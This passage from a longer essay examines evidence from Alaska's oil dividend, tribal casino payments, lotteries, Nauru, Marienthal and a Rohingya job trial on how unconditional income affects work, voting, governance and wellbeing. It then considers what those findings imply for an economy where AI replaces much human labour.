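Scaling up the results of small payments can also underestimate the effect of large ones. Suppose that 100 workers each need $30,000 a year to live on, and that 20 of them dislike their jobs enough to quit as soon as they can afford to. A $1,000 dividend would cause none of them to quit, and multiplying that result by 30 still gives zero. But a $30,000 dividend would cause 20 to quit.

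Even predictions that are arithmetically possible vary widely. A payment of $60,000 a year for 40 years is worth about $1.5 million today at 2.5 percent interest. The American estimate implies that such a payment would lower the chance of working by about 56 percentage points, and the Swedish estimate implies about 22, but neither is dependable for a payment this large.

### Oil and phosphate

The richest Gulf oil states give citizens a large share of their wealth, mostly through public jobs. In Kuwait about four in five employed citizens work for the state, while foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Citizens also get free or subsidized services and occasionally cash, such as the 1,000 dinars (then about $3,500) that Kuwait gave each citizen in 2011. Citizens usually have to hold a post to receive the salary, so high employment does not show that they would work if the same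 money came unconditionally. In some of these jobs there is little to do, so the employment rate may also overstate how much citizens work.

The Osage of Oklahoma received something closer to a dividend. They kept the rights to the oil under their reservation, and a 1906 law divided the income equally among the 2,229 people on the tribal roll. Each share, called a headright, paid more than $13,000 in 1925, roughly ten times a typical American's yearly wage. Children born after the roll closed got a share only if they inherited one.

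Federal law treated many Osage as unfit to manage their own money. Local courts appointed guardians for them, often white businessmen or lawyers, and many guardians stole from their wards. Outsiders could also inherit headrights, which gave them a motive for murder. William Hale, a rancher, had several members of one family killed so that their shares would pass to his nephew's wife, and through her to his nephew. At least two dozen Osage died in suspicious circumstances in the early 1920s. In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting headrights from anyone of half or more Osage ancestry.

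These crimes are well documented, but we can learn little from the records about how a large income affects work, since many recipients could not freely spend their own money. The killings happened because outsiders could inherit the shares. A modern dividend that ends at the recipient's death would not create that motive, though a corrupt guardian could still steal from it.

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, took control of its phosphate mines around 1970 and briefly had one of the world's highest incomes per person. Landowners received royalties, so the payments were unequal. The government charged no income tax, provided free health care and schooling, and employed most of the Nauruans who worked. Foreign workers did much of the mining.

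By the early 2000s Nauru had exhausted most of its easily mined phosphate. Overspending, bad investments and corruption had also used up most of the trust fund meant to replace the phosphate income. Creditors seized its overseas property in 2004, and most adults on the island had no job. Nauru also has very high rates of obesity and diabetes. Both conditions became common on much poorer Pacific islands too as people switched to imported food, so the idleness and easy money that people sometimes blame can't be the whole explanation.

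### What the cases have in common

In most of these places, other people did the work. The Shakopee tribe is the largest employer in its county and has far more employees than members. Foreigners kept Nauru's mines and the Gulf's private companies running. A group can live well without working if it owns something valuable and can hire others, but these cases do not show what happens when nobody nearby has a job.

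The income also tended to depend on one source. The Saginaw Chippewa cut their payments when casino revenue fell. Williams reports that the Mashantucket Pequot in Connecticut, who had paid members as much as $120,000 a year, stopped the payments after running up $2 billion in debt. A family that loses a $1,200 supplement can usually get by on its wages, but someone who has lived on $120,000 a year since the age of 18 may have no work experience. Nauru's collapse was worse because the whole country lost its income at once.

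There is little evidence on how people spent their time. Tax records show when lottery winners work less, but not whether they spend the extra hours with their children or watching television. The Shakopee reports mention travel, hobbies and committee work, but not how many members did each. Researchers would need time diaries, in which people record what they do over a day, ideally including some from before the payments began.

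Selection also limits the comparison. Journalists visit the richest tribe in the country because it is unusual, and give less attention to tribes that pay $20,000 or $60,000 a year, which are more relevant to most proposals. Lottery players chose to buy tickets or open bank accounts that award prizes, though Cesarini and colleagues found that the players' incomes were similar to those of other Swedes of the same age and sex.

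Almost all of the recipients also lived among people who worked for a living. A Swedish lottery winner who quits has friends who are at work all day, which could make leisure lonelier and a job more attractive. If everyone received the same income, more of her friends would be free during the day, and she might be more willing to quit. A Shakopee member who is bored at 30 can also still train as a nurse and get a job at a hospital, which might not be possible after automation.

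## How do dividends change community life, voting and government?

A dividend gives its recipients a financial stake in the government that pays it. They may become more interested in politics, or care mainly about the size of the payment. They also have a reason to care how many other people share the money, and their leaders have a reason to keep paying it.

### Voting

The Great Smoky Mountains Study kept participants' names and birth dates, so researchers could match the families to public voter files, which list who voted in each US election. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) found that the dividend made children from the poorer half of families 8 to 20 percentage points more likely to vote as adults, depending on their age and the measure of voting. Brookings' *How do we get more young people to vote as adults?*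 estimates that only about 25 percent of these children would otherwise ever have voted, so even the low estimate is a rise of about a third. The dividend did not raise turnout among children from better-off families. The published version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (Akee, Copeland, Holbein and Simeonova, 2020), reaches the same conclusions.

Parents received the money directly, but their turnout did not change, whatever their previous income. The researchers suggest that voting is a habit people form when young. An extra $4,000 is unlikely to make a 45-year-old start voting if she never has, but it may change how her son grows up. Finishing high school on time is one likely link, since people with more education vote more. If so, some of the effect may come from the rule that let teenagers collect their trust money earlier if they graduated.

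If the casino had made the whole tribe more interested in politics, or if the tribe had organized a voter registration drive, parents should have voted more too, but their turnout did not change. However, the result comes from the same small sample as the other Eastern Band findings, divided further by income. The voter files also leave out tribal elections, in which members choose the government that runs the dividend.

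Alaska's dividend arrives about a month before the November elections, and James, Rivera and Smith (2022) estimate that a 10 percent larger payment ($182) raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The increase is mostly among young people, poor people and racial minorities. The researchers think the payment makes low-income residents less apathetic, and they found little sign that recipients needed the money to get to the polls.

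Alaska held only ten elections for governor between 1982 and 2018, so one unusual race could affect this estimate considerably. Turnout also rose sharply in November 1982, a month after the first $1,000 cheques, but the same ballot had an open race for governor and a proposal to spend billions of dollars on moving the state capital. Either could have raised turnout. An older payment may have had the opposite effect. Mahdavi (2020) found that elderly long-term residents admitted to a state payment programme before the 1976 election were less likely to vote, though the sample was small.

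The Alaskan and Eastern Band results can both be right. A larger cheque in October may remind Alaskans that the governor has power over the next one, whereas the Eastern Band pays in June and December, and the US president has no say in the amount.

### Marriage, children and moving home

Using tax records covering many tribes, Akee and colleagues found no clear change in marriage among American Indians living on reservations when a dividend began. Among childless members living off reservations, marriage rose by about 1.4 percentage points. The children of reservation families were 4.6 percentage points more likely to be married as adults if their tribe had introduced a dividend before they turned 18, but the margin of error runs from just below zero to almost 10 points.

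The estimated effect on births depends on the comparison group. Compared with their neighbours, American Indians had 0.08 fewer children each after a dividend began. Compared only with one another, they had 0.05 more, or about one extra child for every 20 adults. In their summary, the researchers attribute the increase to people who already had children in 1989, but their estimate for that group is slightly negative and not statistically significant. The figures are preliminary, and we can't tell from them whether tribal dividends raise the birth rate.

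Alaska gives parents a more direct incentive to have children than the Eastern Band does, because they receive a baby's dividend themselves from the year of birth. *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility* compares births in Alaska with those in other states around 1982 and finds an increase in Alaska. The oil boom was also bringing young workers to Alaska then, so other states are an imperfect comparison.

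Both dividends and casinos drew members back to reservations, even though a member in Chicago usually receives the same amount as one on the reservation. The money may buy more where housing is cheap, and a tribe that can afford a dividend may also be building homes and clinics that only residents can easily use. Moving back could affect family life, for example by helping a single member meet a partner from the same community. Akee and colleagues do not adjust for these later moves, so their estimates for marriage and births may include the effects of moving.

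### Who counts as a member

Every new member of a tribe reduces everyone else's dividend. Suppose that a tribe shares $20 million among 1,000 people:

dividend with 1,000 members = $20 million ÷ 1,000 = $20,000

dividend after removing 100 = $20 million ÷ 900 = $22,222

Each remaining member gains $2,222 a year, while each person removed loses $20,000 a year along with political rights, access to tribal services and a recognized place in the community. Those removed have few ways to appeal, because the US Supreme Court left membership disputes largely to the tribes in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978).

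The Pechanga Band in southern California removed two extended families from membership in 2004 and 2006, when its members were reportedly receiving well over $100,000 a year. Those removed blamed greed, and the tribe said it was enforcing its ancestry rules. In *Dismembered* (2017), David Wilkins and Shelly Hulse Wilkins count almost 80 tribes that have removed members. Besides money, they describe family feuds and struggles for office, and some of the tribes paid little or no dividend. Nobody has shown how many of the removals would have happened without casinos.

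Money may also lead more people to apply for tribal membership, which could help explain the Michigan tribes' rapid growth in the 1990s. Alaska avoids most disputes over who qualifies because anyone can qualify by living there for a calendar year and intending to stay, and newcomers get equal shares.

### Casinos that reopened sooner

COVID-19 forced tribal governments to choose between income and safety. Tribes could set their own closing rules regardless of what their state decided, and every tribal casino closed for a time. In *Effects of per capita payments on governance*, Crepelle, Mahdavi and Parker (2022) recorded how many days 444 casinos were closed between February 2020 and February 2022, though they could fully analyse only 210 to 226 of them. Casinos closed for an average of about 90 days if their tribe had ever paid a dividend and 120 days if it had not.

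After adjusting for casino size, population and, in some versions, the state, they report that dividends went with 17 to 29 percent fewer days closed. Their summary describes this as staying open "17–29% longer", which is easy to misread. Using the simple averages over 731 days:

days open with a dividend = 731 − 90 = 641

days open without a dividend = 731 − 120 = 611

So the casinos in tribes with dividends were open for only about 5 percent more days, although they were closed for a quarter fewer.

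Crepelle and colleagues argue that leaders who pay a dividend face more pressure from voters to reopen a casino after it shuts, because members who rely on the payment lose grocery money immediately. Where the tribe keeps the profits, members may instead face a delayed language class or lose a recreation centre that few people wanted to visit during a pandemic.

Tribes that pay dividends tend to be smaller and to have larger casinos closer to cities, and larger casinos generally reopened sooner. Crepelle and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain away the result only if it were more than three times as strongly related to both dividends and closures as casino size or reservation population is. This makes such an explanation less likely, but tribes weren't randomly assigned to pay dividends. Some casinos owned by paying tribes also stayed closed for a long time. The Ho-Chunk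 Nation in Wisconsin had to suspend its dividend after closing all six of its casinos in March 2020. It began reopening them in May, but its casino in Tomah was closed for over 470 days, one of the longest closures of any casino.

The outcome measured was days closed, not infections, so it is unknown whether the earlier reopenings made more people ill. The effect was close to zero near high-income counties, where members had better chances of earning money elsewhere. This suggests that the pressure comes from members who need the dividend, rather than from all who receive it.

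### The 2016 veto

Jay Hammond, the governor who created Alaska's dividend, hoped it would protect the Permanent Fund. He reasoned that if every resident had a stake in the fund, politicians who raided it would lose votes at the next election. This worked for more than 30 years. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's investment earnings to balance the budget, and 83 percent said no.

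Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, leaving Alaska, which has no income tax or general sales tax, with a large budget deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend. Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, sued along with two former Republican legislators, Rick Halford and Clem Tillion. As Lester explains, they argued that the 1976 amendment creating the fund had exempted the dividend from the ordinary budget, so the governor could not veto it.

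The case depended on a clause that forbids the state to reserve a stream of revenue permanently for one purpose, so that each year's legislature can decide how to spend the available money. The 1976 amendment made an exception for putting oil revenue into the fund. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court held that the exception did not cover paying dividends. Legislators must therefore approve the dividend every year, like any other spending, and the governor can reduce it. The formula is still law, but it does not oblige the state to pay.

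In 2018 legislators began using the fund's income to pay for government as well. They now take 5 percent of the fund's average value over several years and divide the money between dividends and services, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools, ferries and health care unless the state raises taxes or spends its savings.

Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won the governorship that year after promising residents up to $6,700 each, including the amounts they had lost in 2016 and 2017. He then vetoed $444 million of other spending. According to Robyn Sundlee's article on Brown University's website, opponents threatened a recall vote, Dunleavy restored some of the funding, and residents received $1,600 each. The final cuts still included $130 million from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and $70 million from the state university. Sundlee, who had managed a Democratic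 legislator's campaign, concludes that the dividend had taken over state politics.

### Dividends, schools and taxes

More than 600,000 people receive the dividend, so each additional $100 costs the state over $60 million. In April 2025 Dunleavy vetoed an increase of $1,000 per student in school funding, and The Alaska Current (2025) reported that a senior senator doubted the state could have kept paying for it. In May legislators overrode another veto to pass a smaller increase. Dunleavy then cut $122 million from the budget, nearly half of it from public schools (Sorrell, *Dunleavy Signs $14.7 Billion Alaska Budget, Vetoes $50 million From Education Funding*). Legislators overrode the school cut in August.

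Budget negotiators settled on a $1,000 dividend that year with little argument while cutting services, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD, vote expected as soon as Tuesday* (2025).

The first proposals for the 2026 budget covered a wider range, from no dividend in the initial House draft to $3,650 in Dunleavy's plan, though Sabbatini (2026), in *Dunleavy's budget has a $3,650 PFD. The House's is $0*, reported that nobody expected either. In April a House committee voted 6–5 for the full formula amount, which would have used nearly half of the state's $3 billion reserve (KMXT, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026). The House then passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend and almost $158 million extra for schools (Smith, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*, 2026). The extra school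 money was equivalent to about $260 per dividend recipient.

According to an Anchorage Daily News report carried by the Miami Herald in May 2026, the House passed the final agreement by 21 votes to 19, and the Republican minority wanted larger payments. The agreement was for $1,200, including energy relief. Part of that year's unexpected oil revenue also went to school repairs.

Cutting a dividend is in effect a tax, and it affects poor residents most. A $2,000 cut equals 10% of a $20,000 income but only 1% of a $200,000 income. An income tax would spread the cost differently and also reach people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for a larger dividend, makes this argument. Opponents of an income tax reply that residents should not pay tax so that the state can send them cheques.

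Candidates nevertheless promise more every election year, as Persily (2026) complains in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*. Walker, running for governor again, instead proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000, as Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, won the election. According to Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, he wants to change how the constitution treats the fund, and would consider a constitutional guarantee of a dividend as part of a compromise that also raises new revenue.

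Keithley wants the constitution to reserve half of the yearly withdrawal from the fund for dividends. A rough calculation for the 2027 fiscal year, with about 620,000 recipients, shows the cost:

dividend = 0.5 × $4.0 billion ÷ 620,000 = about $3,200

extra cost compared with $1,000 each = $2.0 billion − $0.62 billion = about $1.4 billion

The state would have to find that $1.4 billion every year through taxes, spending cuts or higher oil revenue. By Keithley's figures, this would still average about 29 percent less over the next decade than the existing formula provides. An amendment needs approval from two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters.

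Hammond's plan has protected the fund better than the dividend. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but the dividend depends on an ordinary law, and in 2026 residents got little more than a quarter of what that law provides, excluding the energy payment. The dividend's popularity has stopped politicians from abolishing it, and large payments have occasionally returned, as in 2022, when oil prices were high and an election was due. But voters who want a $3,800 dividend may also want teachers in their children's schools, and no candidate has found a way to fund both without new revenue. Residents can reasonably count on receiving a dividend each year, but not on the amount.

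### Governments that live on resource income

Most governments depend on taxes from people who work, so they need citizens who are educated, healthy and willing to pay, and those citizens expect something in return. Rentier-state theory, which Hossein Mahdavy developed in 1970 in writing about Iran, concerns governments that live mainly on rent, meaning income from a resource such as oil. Such a government needs its people's taxes and work less, so it has less reason to listen to them. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, as the Gulf states do, or pay for a larger police force.

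Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, examined 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after adjusting for income and other differences. But a dictatorship may depend on oil because it has damaged its other industries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore compared countries with their own pasts, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began keeping much more of the profit.

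Experiments have also produced mixed results on the theory's central step, that people watch their own taxes more closely than a windfall. Laura Paler (2013) found in an Indonesian district that people who thought of public money as their taxes were more willing to monitor the government. But Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues (2019) found that people in Ghana and Uganda demanded as much accountability for oil money and foreign aid as for taxes.

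Norway is the usual counterexample. It discovered a large oilfield in 1969, built a fund now worth roughly $2 trillion, and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a stable democracy with capable courts and civil servants when the oil arrived. It also kept taxing its people heavily, and taxes still bring in around two-fifths of national income. Most adults work, and the government limits how much it takes from the fund. Norway shows that oil does not have to ruin a democracy, but it offers little evidence about a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

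Alaska is a closer test, because it abolished its income tax in 1980 and has since funded its government mostly from oil and investment income. Its elections remain competitive, and the threat of a recall made a governor reverse some of his cuts. Kaznacheev contrasts Alaska with Venezuela and Libya and argues that the difference lies in who controls the money. Alaska has outside help, though. The US Constitution guarantees Alaskans' basic rights, federal courts enforce them, and residents still pay federal income tax.

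Tribal governments are an even better test in one respect, because they have limited power to tax and a successful casino can supply most of their revenue without employing many members. The Shakopee Mdewakanton's government needs hardly any of its members to work, yet it has kept paying them. Members jointly own the casino and can vote their leaders out, which seems to be enough to protect the payments in a community of a few hundred people. This protection can fail when a majority votes to take the money from a minority, as removals of members from other tribes show.

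In both settings, governments with dividends seem very responsive to people who want the payment. The danger is that voters will judge leaders on little else. Crepelle and colleagues suggest that recipients who can buy services privately pay less attention to how well the government provides them. Alaska's arguments over schools show that many voters there still care about public services as well as the dividend.

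### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. Companies and governments now have a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because they benefit from educated, healthy workers. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, their income would come from data centres and the companies that own them, and spending on people would no longer pay for itself. People would also lose much of their bargaining power, because a strike achieves nothing when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a government can ignore a taxpayers' revolt when hardly anyone earns a taxable wage.

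A dividend wouldn't remove this problem, since recipients would depend on whoever controls the source of the money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a related argument that governments serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI reduced that need, people could lose influence even if no AI system rebelled.

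Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway's democracy survived oil, and a country that is democratic when AI income arrives might keep its elections and courts too. Retired people do little paid work and often pay less tax than workers, yet politicians court them because they vote. But their political strength may depend partly on support from workers, who expect to retire themselves and have parents to support. Nobody knows how well it would last without those workers.

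AI income may also be harder for one government to monopolize than oil income, because several competing companies can build AI systems and sell them worldwide, while an oilfield sits in one place. If low prices spread the benefits widely, people would depend less on state payments. But if a few companies supplied most of the tax revenue, a government might listen to them more than to its voters.

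The dividend studies only help a little in choosing between these arguments, because Alaskans and tribal members kept both their votes and the chance to earn a living elsewhere. An Alaskan who lost $1,030 in 2016 still had a salary from an employer who needed her, and she could move to Seattle if the state's schools declined. Near high-income counties, where tribal members had good alternatives, dividends made no detectable difference to how soon casinos reopened. After automation, people might have only their votes. Voters with no other income would probably defend a dividend much more fiercely than Alaskans have, and might accept greater risks to keep it.

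## Which benefits depend on there being jobs?

People who worked less because of a dividend could usually go back to work if they changed their minds. After automation, many people would not have that choice. A dividend could replace their pay but might not replace the routine or respect that came with the job.

### The same money with and without a job

The value of work apart from its pay is hard to measure, because people who lose a job normally lose the work and the pay together. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the two in camps in southern Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees who fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. The refugees cannot legally take formal jobs, and only 11 percent of those in the study had worked in the previous month.

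The researchers randomly divided 745 adults into three groups for eight weeks. One group got a part-time job that paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. Another got the same 450 taka for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and a control group answered the survey for 50 taka. About three days a week, the workers walked around their part of the camp four times a day and marked on a picture sheet what 15 of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day.

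The job raised an index of mental and social wellbeing, built from standardized scores, by 0.21. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically significant, even though the researchers estimate that the cash at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week. Workers also had fewer symptoms of depression than the control group (by 0.24 standard deviations) and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. When the researchers offered the workers one more week, about 70 percent were willing to work it without pay. More than half still preferred unpaid work when they could have earned 200 taka for a short survey instead.

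Relief from boredom does not seem to explain the benefit, because the refugees who had been idle for most of the day gained no more than the others. The clearest change was in how people ranked their own value to their family. Men ranked themselves higher when they had the job and lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

The job was close to make-work, and Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organized something similar themselves. This suggests that a job might help people even if the work were economically unnecessary. But the workers believed that aid organizations would use their data to improve services. Someone who knew that a camera could do the same count for almost nothing might take less pride in the work. The trial also lasted only two months, in a conservative community that expects men to provide for their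 families, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in other settings.

### An Austrian village without work

The textile factory that supported Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed in 1929. When a team of researchers arrived more than two years later, only about 80 of the 1,500 inhabitants had work. Migrant Knowledge (2020), a history website, reports that the team kept records on 478 families and collected detailed time sheets from 80 people.

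Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel call the villagers' free time a "tragic gift" in *Marienthal*. Library loans fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although people had more time to read and the library had stopped charging. The Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members and the athletic club lost half, although both had cut their fees to almost nothing for the unemployed. One man accounted for part of his morning with the words "In the meantime midday comes around." Nearly two-thirds of the men the researchers watched on the main street stopped at least twice. Women walked faster and stopped less, because most of them still had a household to run.

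But the villagers were also very poor. They lived on about a quarter of their normal wages, and most families ate meat once a week or less, usually horse. Lazarsfeld (1932) reports in *An unemployed village* that attitudes closely followed income. Families that still made plans had an average of 34 schillings a month, those that had resigned themselves had 30, and those that had given up had 23. Money therefore seems to have affected how people coped even when nobody in the family had a job. The poorest families may also have been out of work the longest, though, since relief payments shrank over time.

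The relief also differed from a dividend in that officials could stop paying anyone they caught doing casual work. Villagers reported one another, with 28 denunciations in 1930–31 compared with 9 in the two years before. A man in Marienthal who received a dividend could have repaired neighbours' roofs for money without fear of losing the dividend.

The researchers' politics may have influenced their interpretation. Many of them were socialists, and *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey 2021) places the study within Austrian Marxists' debates about the future of the working class. This matters little for the library records, but the team relied on its own judgement to classify 70 percent of families as resigned.

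Ninety years later, from 2020 to 2024, the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every long-term unemployed resident of the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, studied the first 62 participants and randomly chose which would start four months before the others. Those who had started reported more structure in their day, more social contact and more recognition than those still waiting, and the gains largely persisted in later years. Their incomes also rose, so this trial, unlike the refugee trial, does not separate the effects of work from those of money. Nobody who finished the preparatory training turned down the job.

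### Losing a job and retiring from one

Studies of job loss in rich countries also find harm beyond the loss of pay. Sonja Kassenboehmer and John Haisken-DeNew (2009) found that Germans' life satisfaction fell sharply when they became unemployed, even when they lost their jobs because their employer closed down. But unemployed people may not have worse days overall. Andreas Knabe and colleagues (2010) asked Germans to reconstruct the previous day hour by hour. Unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, and sadder during similar activities. Yet their average mood over the day was about the same, because they spent working hours doing things they enjoyed more.

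Part of the dissatisfaction may come from failing to do what others expect. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, tested this with seven years of British survey data, using a standard questionnaire on psychological distress to measure wellbeing. Clark found that unemployment hurt less when more people in the same region or household were also unemployed, and that this effect was much stronger for men. *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany* reviews several possible reasons: there is less stigma, there are more unemployed people to spend time with, and it is easier to blame the economy instead of oneself.

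All of these would apply after automation, but the evidence is mixed. The pattern held for men but not for women in Germany, and another analysis of German and Swiss surveys found no such effect. Even in a region with high unemployment, most people who want a job have one, so these studies cannot show what happens when hardly anyone has one.

Retirement is a better test of the norm, because people don't expect a 70-year-old to have a job. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed Germans who retired. Life satisfaction changed little among those who had been working but rose substantially among those who had been unemployed. A man who moves from unemployment benefit to a pension still has no job and spends his days in much the same way. The main change is that he is now a pensioner, which carries no stigma.

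The effects of retirement on health are less clear. Peter Eibich (2015) found that retirement improved Germans' mental health and their own ratings of their health, partly through more sleep and exercise. But in the United States, Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that men's deaths rose by about 2 percent at 62, the age at which many claim a pension and stop working.

| Situation | Is it normal not to have a job? | Is the income secure? | How people fared |
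|---|---|---|---|
| Rohingya camps | Yes | Basic rations, little cash | Most were depressed, and a job helped more than cash |
| Marienthal, early 1930s | Yes | No, relief shrank and could stop | Most were resigned, and the poorest coped worst |
| Unemployment in rich countries | No | Usually lower and temporary | Less satisfied, though in some countries less so where many were unemployed |
| Retirement | Yes, at that age | Usually, for life | Little change in satisfaction for workers, a gain for the unemployed |

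Retirement is closest to a world in which everyone receives a good dividend and few people work. But retirees can look back on decades of work, and many chose when to stop. A 20-year-old who has never had a job might not feel the same. The camps and Marienthal show that people can suffer from idleness even when nearly everyone around them is idle, but both were so poor that they are weak evidence about life on a comfortable income.

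Men were more affected than women in the camps, in Marienthal and in the British surveys. In the camps and Marienthal, women had children and a household to look after, and others recognized this as their role. The men may therefore have been hurt by the lack of any recognized role, which something other than a job could in principle provide. Women can be hurt in this way too, since many now see a job as part of their role.

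### Could people find status elsewhere?

Some economists expect paid work to survive wherever customers want a person to do it. In *Transformative AI*, a speech to the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) describes a hopeful future in which people prosper in an economy built on the human touch. For example, families might still pay a person to sit with an elderly parent, even if a robot could do it more cheaply.

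In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier argues that people can live meaningful lives without work, as much of humanity did before anyone thought of work as a source of meaning. But they also need other people's respect. Jobs let people earn respect through what they do, and without jobs it would depend more on their family and social group. She expects this to make people more conformist and less welcoming to outsiders.

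One of her examples is Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in an American city, almost none of whom had a job. They spent much of their time raising money as board members of charities and orchestras. About a third disliked this work but felt obliged to do it, and few cared much whether it achieved anything. One prominent volunteer told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." The comment fits the refugee trial, where a job of little practical importance made people feel more valuable.

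Another example is the Italian American community in Boston that Herbert Gans described in 1962. Its members had jobs, but they got their status from loyalty to a close group of relatives and friends. They enjoyed a warm social life, but bullied boys who did too well at school.

These comparisons are imperfect. Gans thought the Bostonians' distrust of outsiders was mostly a reasonable response to poverty. A dividend would relieve that poverty, and it would also let a young woman leave a controlling family, as a wage does now. Collier replies that people who depend on their relationships for identity and belonging are not fully independent, even if they have enough money.

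David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2019) studied American areas that lost factory jobs to foreign competition. Young men there were more often idle and more likely to die early, fewer people married, and more children grew up in poor single-parent homes. This gives some support to those who expect worse outcomes after automation, but it is more relevant to a period when automation has replaced some workers and spared others. The men in the study had lost income and fallen behind women and workers elsewhere. The losses of income and rank would both be smaller if everyone lost their jobs and received the same dividend.

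People can get respect without a job, but alternatives may take a long time to develop. The Boston families had inherited their way of life from village grandparents, while the men of Marienthal had found no alternative after two years. The risk of losing respect is probably greatest if jobs disappear quickly, and for people whose families value them mainly for their earnings.

### What schooling is worth without wages

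The best-known benefit of the Eastern Band's dividend is the extra year of education among the poorest children. Much of its value today is higher pay. Economists often estimate that a year of schooling raises wages by around 10 percent, so for someone who would otherwise earn $40,000:

yearly gain = 10 percent × $40,000 = $4,000

If automation reduced that wage to $5,000, the same percentage would be worth $500, and it would be worth nothing to someone who never had a job. The percentage itself would rise if only highly educated people could still find work, and fall if AI replaced lawyers and programmers before plumbers. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* lists education among eight challenges for governments, because advanced AI could reduce the value of what people learn.

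Schooling also has benefits besides higher pay. Philip Oreopoulos and Kjell Salvanes (2009) argue that these are at least as large as the gain in pay, because people with more education tend to make better decisions about health, marriage and raising children. Some of these benefits come through jobs. An American graduate, for example, may be healthier partly because her employer provides insurance and her work is safe. But being able to understand a doctor's advice or follow an election would be useful in any economy.

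Teenagers might also have less reason to stay in school. In Marienthal, the researchers offered a new pair of trousers for the best essay on "How I see my future", and only 15 young people entered. The five apprentices wrote about specific plans in their trade, while the others wrote only general hopes, such as for the arrival of socialism. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a route into a job helps young people plan. On the other hand, teenagers would no longer leave school early for casino jobs. The Eastern Band's rule that gives graduates their trust money sooner would also still work, because the reward comes from the tribe, not an employer.

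Only some of the benefits of improved conscientiousness depend on there being jobs. Employers pay for reliability, and that benefit would shrink. But a child who lies less and keeps his temper is easier to live with, both as a child and as an adult, and he may have a better marriage later.

Less anxiety, calmer parents and better physical health are valuable even without a labour market. A ten-year-old who sleeps well and hears fewer arguments is better off that week, whatever happens to wages by the time she is 30. These gains could still disappear if parents suffered from having no work. In Marienthal, the Christmas presents children wished for cost an average of 12 schillings, compared with 36 in nearby villages, and almost a third of the children wrote what they would have wanted if their parents had jobs. Most of that difference probably reflects poverty, which a good dividend would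 prevent. The refugee trial is more worrying, because fathers who felt less valuable when they received only cash might be less patient at home.

### When does it matter if people work less?

The usual objection to unconditional income is that people will work less. People in the dividend studies worked slightly less, and larger payments would probably reduce work more. How much this matters depends on how much the economy needs the work.

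Even now, an hour of work given up is only a partial loss. A cleaner earning $20 an hour might use her dividend to take Friday afternoon off because she would rather have the time than the pay. Other people lose mainly the tax on her wages, perhaps $5 an hour. The loss becomes serious when many people do this, because there is less to buy and less tax revenue for public services.

For small changes, a rough rule is:

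percentage fall in output = labour's share of income × percentage fall in hours

Workers receive about 60 percent of income in the United States. If a dividend reduced hours by 2 percent, output would fall by about 1.2 percent. If automation had cut labour's share to 10 percent, the same reduction would lower output by only 0.2 percent. The difference is greater for a payment large enough to live on. If people gave up half of all working hours, a standard model (Cobb–Douglas) implies that output would fall by about 34 percent at today's share and 7 percent at a 10 percent share.

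If machines could do everything that people do, at lower cost, the objection would disappear. The distress of unemployment would also lose whatever usefulness it has. Clark found that people whose wellbeing fell most when they lost their job were less likely to stay unemployed, presumably because they searched harder, which would not help if there were no vacancies.

The objection would remain strong during a long partial transition. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed a "messy middle" of this kind. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 staff, and AI takes over the work of 700 clerks, technicians and managers but cannot replace the 300 nurses. If a generous dividend leads one nurse in ten to quit, the hospital loses 30 nurses it still needs. The 700 former employees can't replace them until some have trained as nurses. The hospital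 can raise nurses' pay to persuade them to stay, but patients or taxpayers would have to cover the higher wages.

In such an economy, labour's share of income might fall slowly, because the remaining human tasks would limit total output and command high pay. A dividend large enough to live on could then cause shortages even if machines did most of the work. Education would keep much of its market value. A girl who left school at 16 because she expected no jobs would be 46 at the end of a 30-year transition, and could have spent most of those years in well-paid work.

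## What changes when a whole country lives on the payment?

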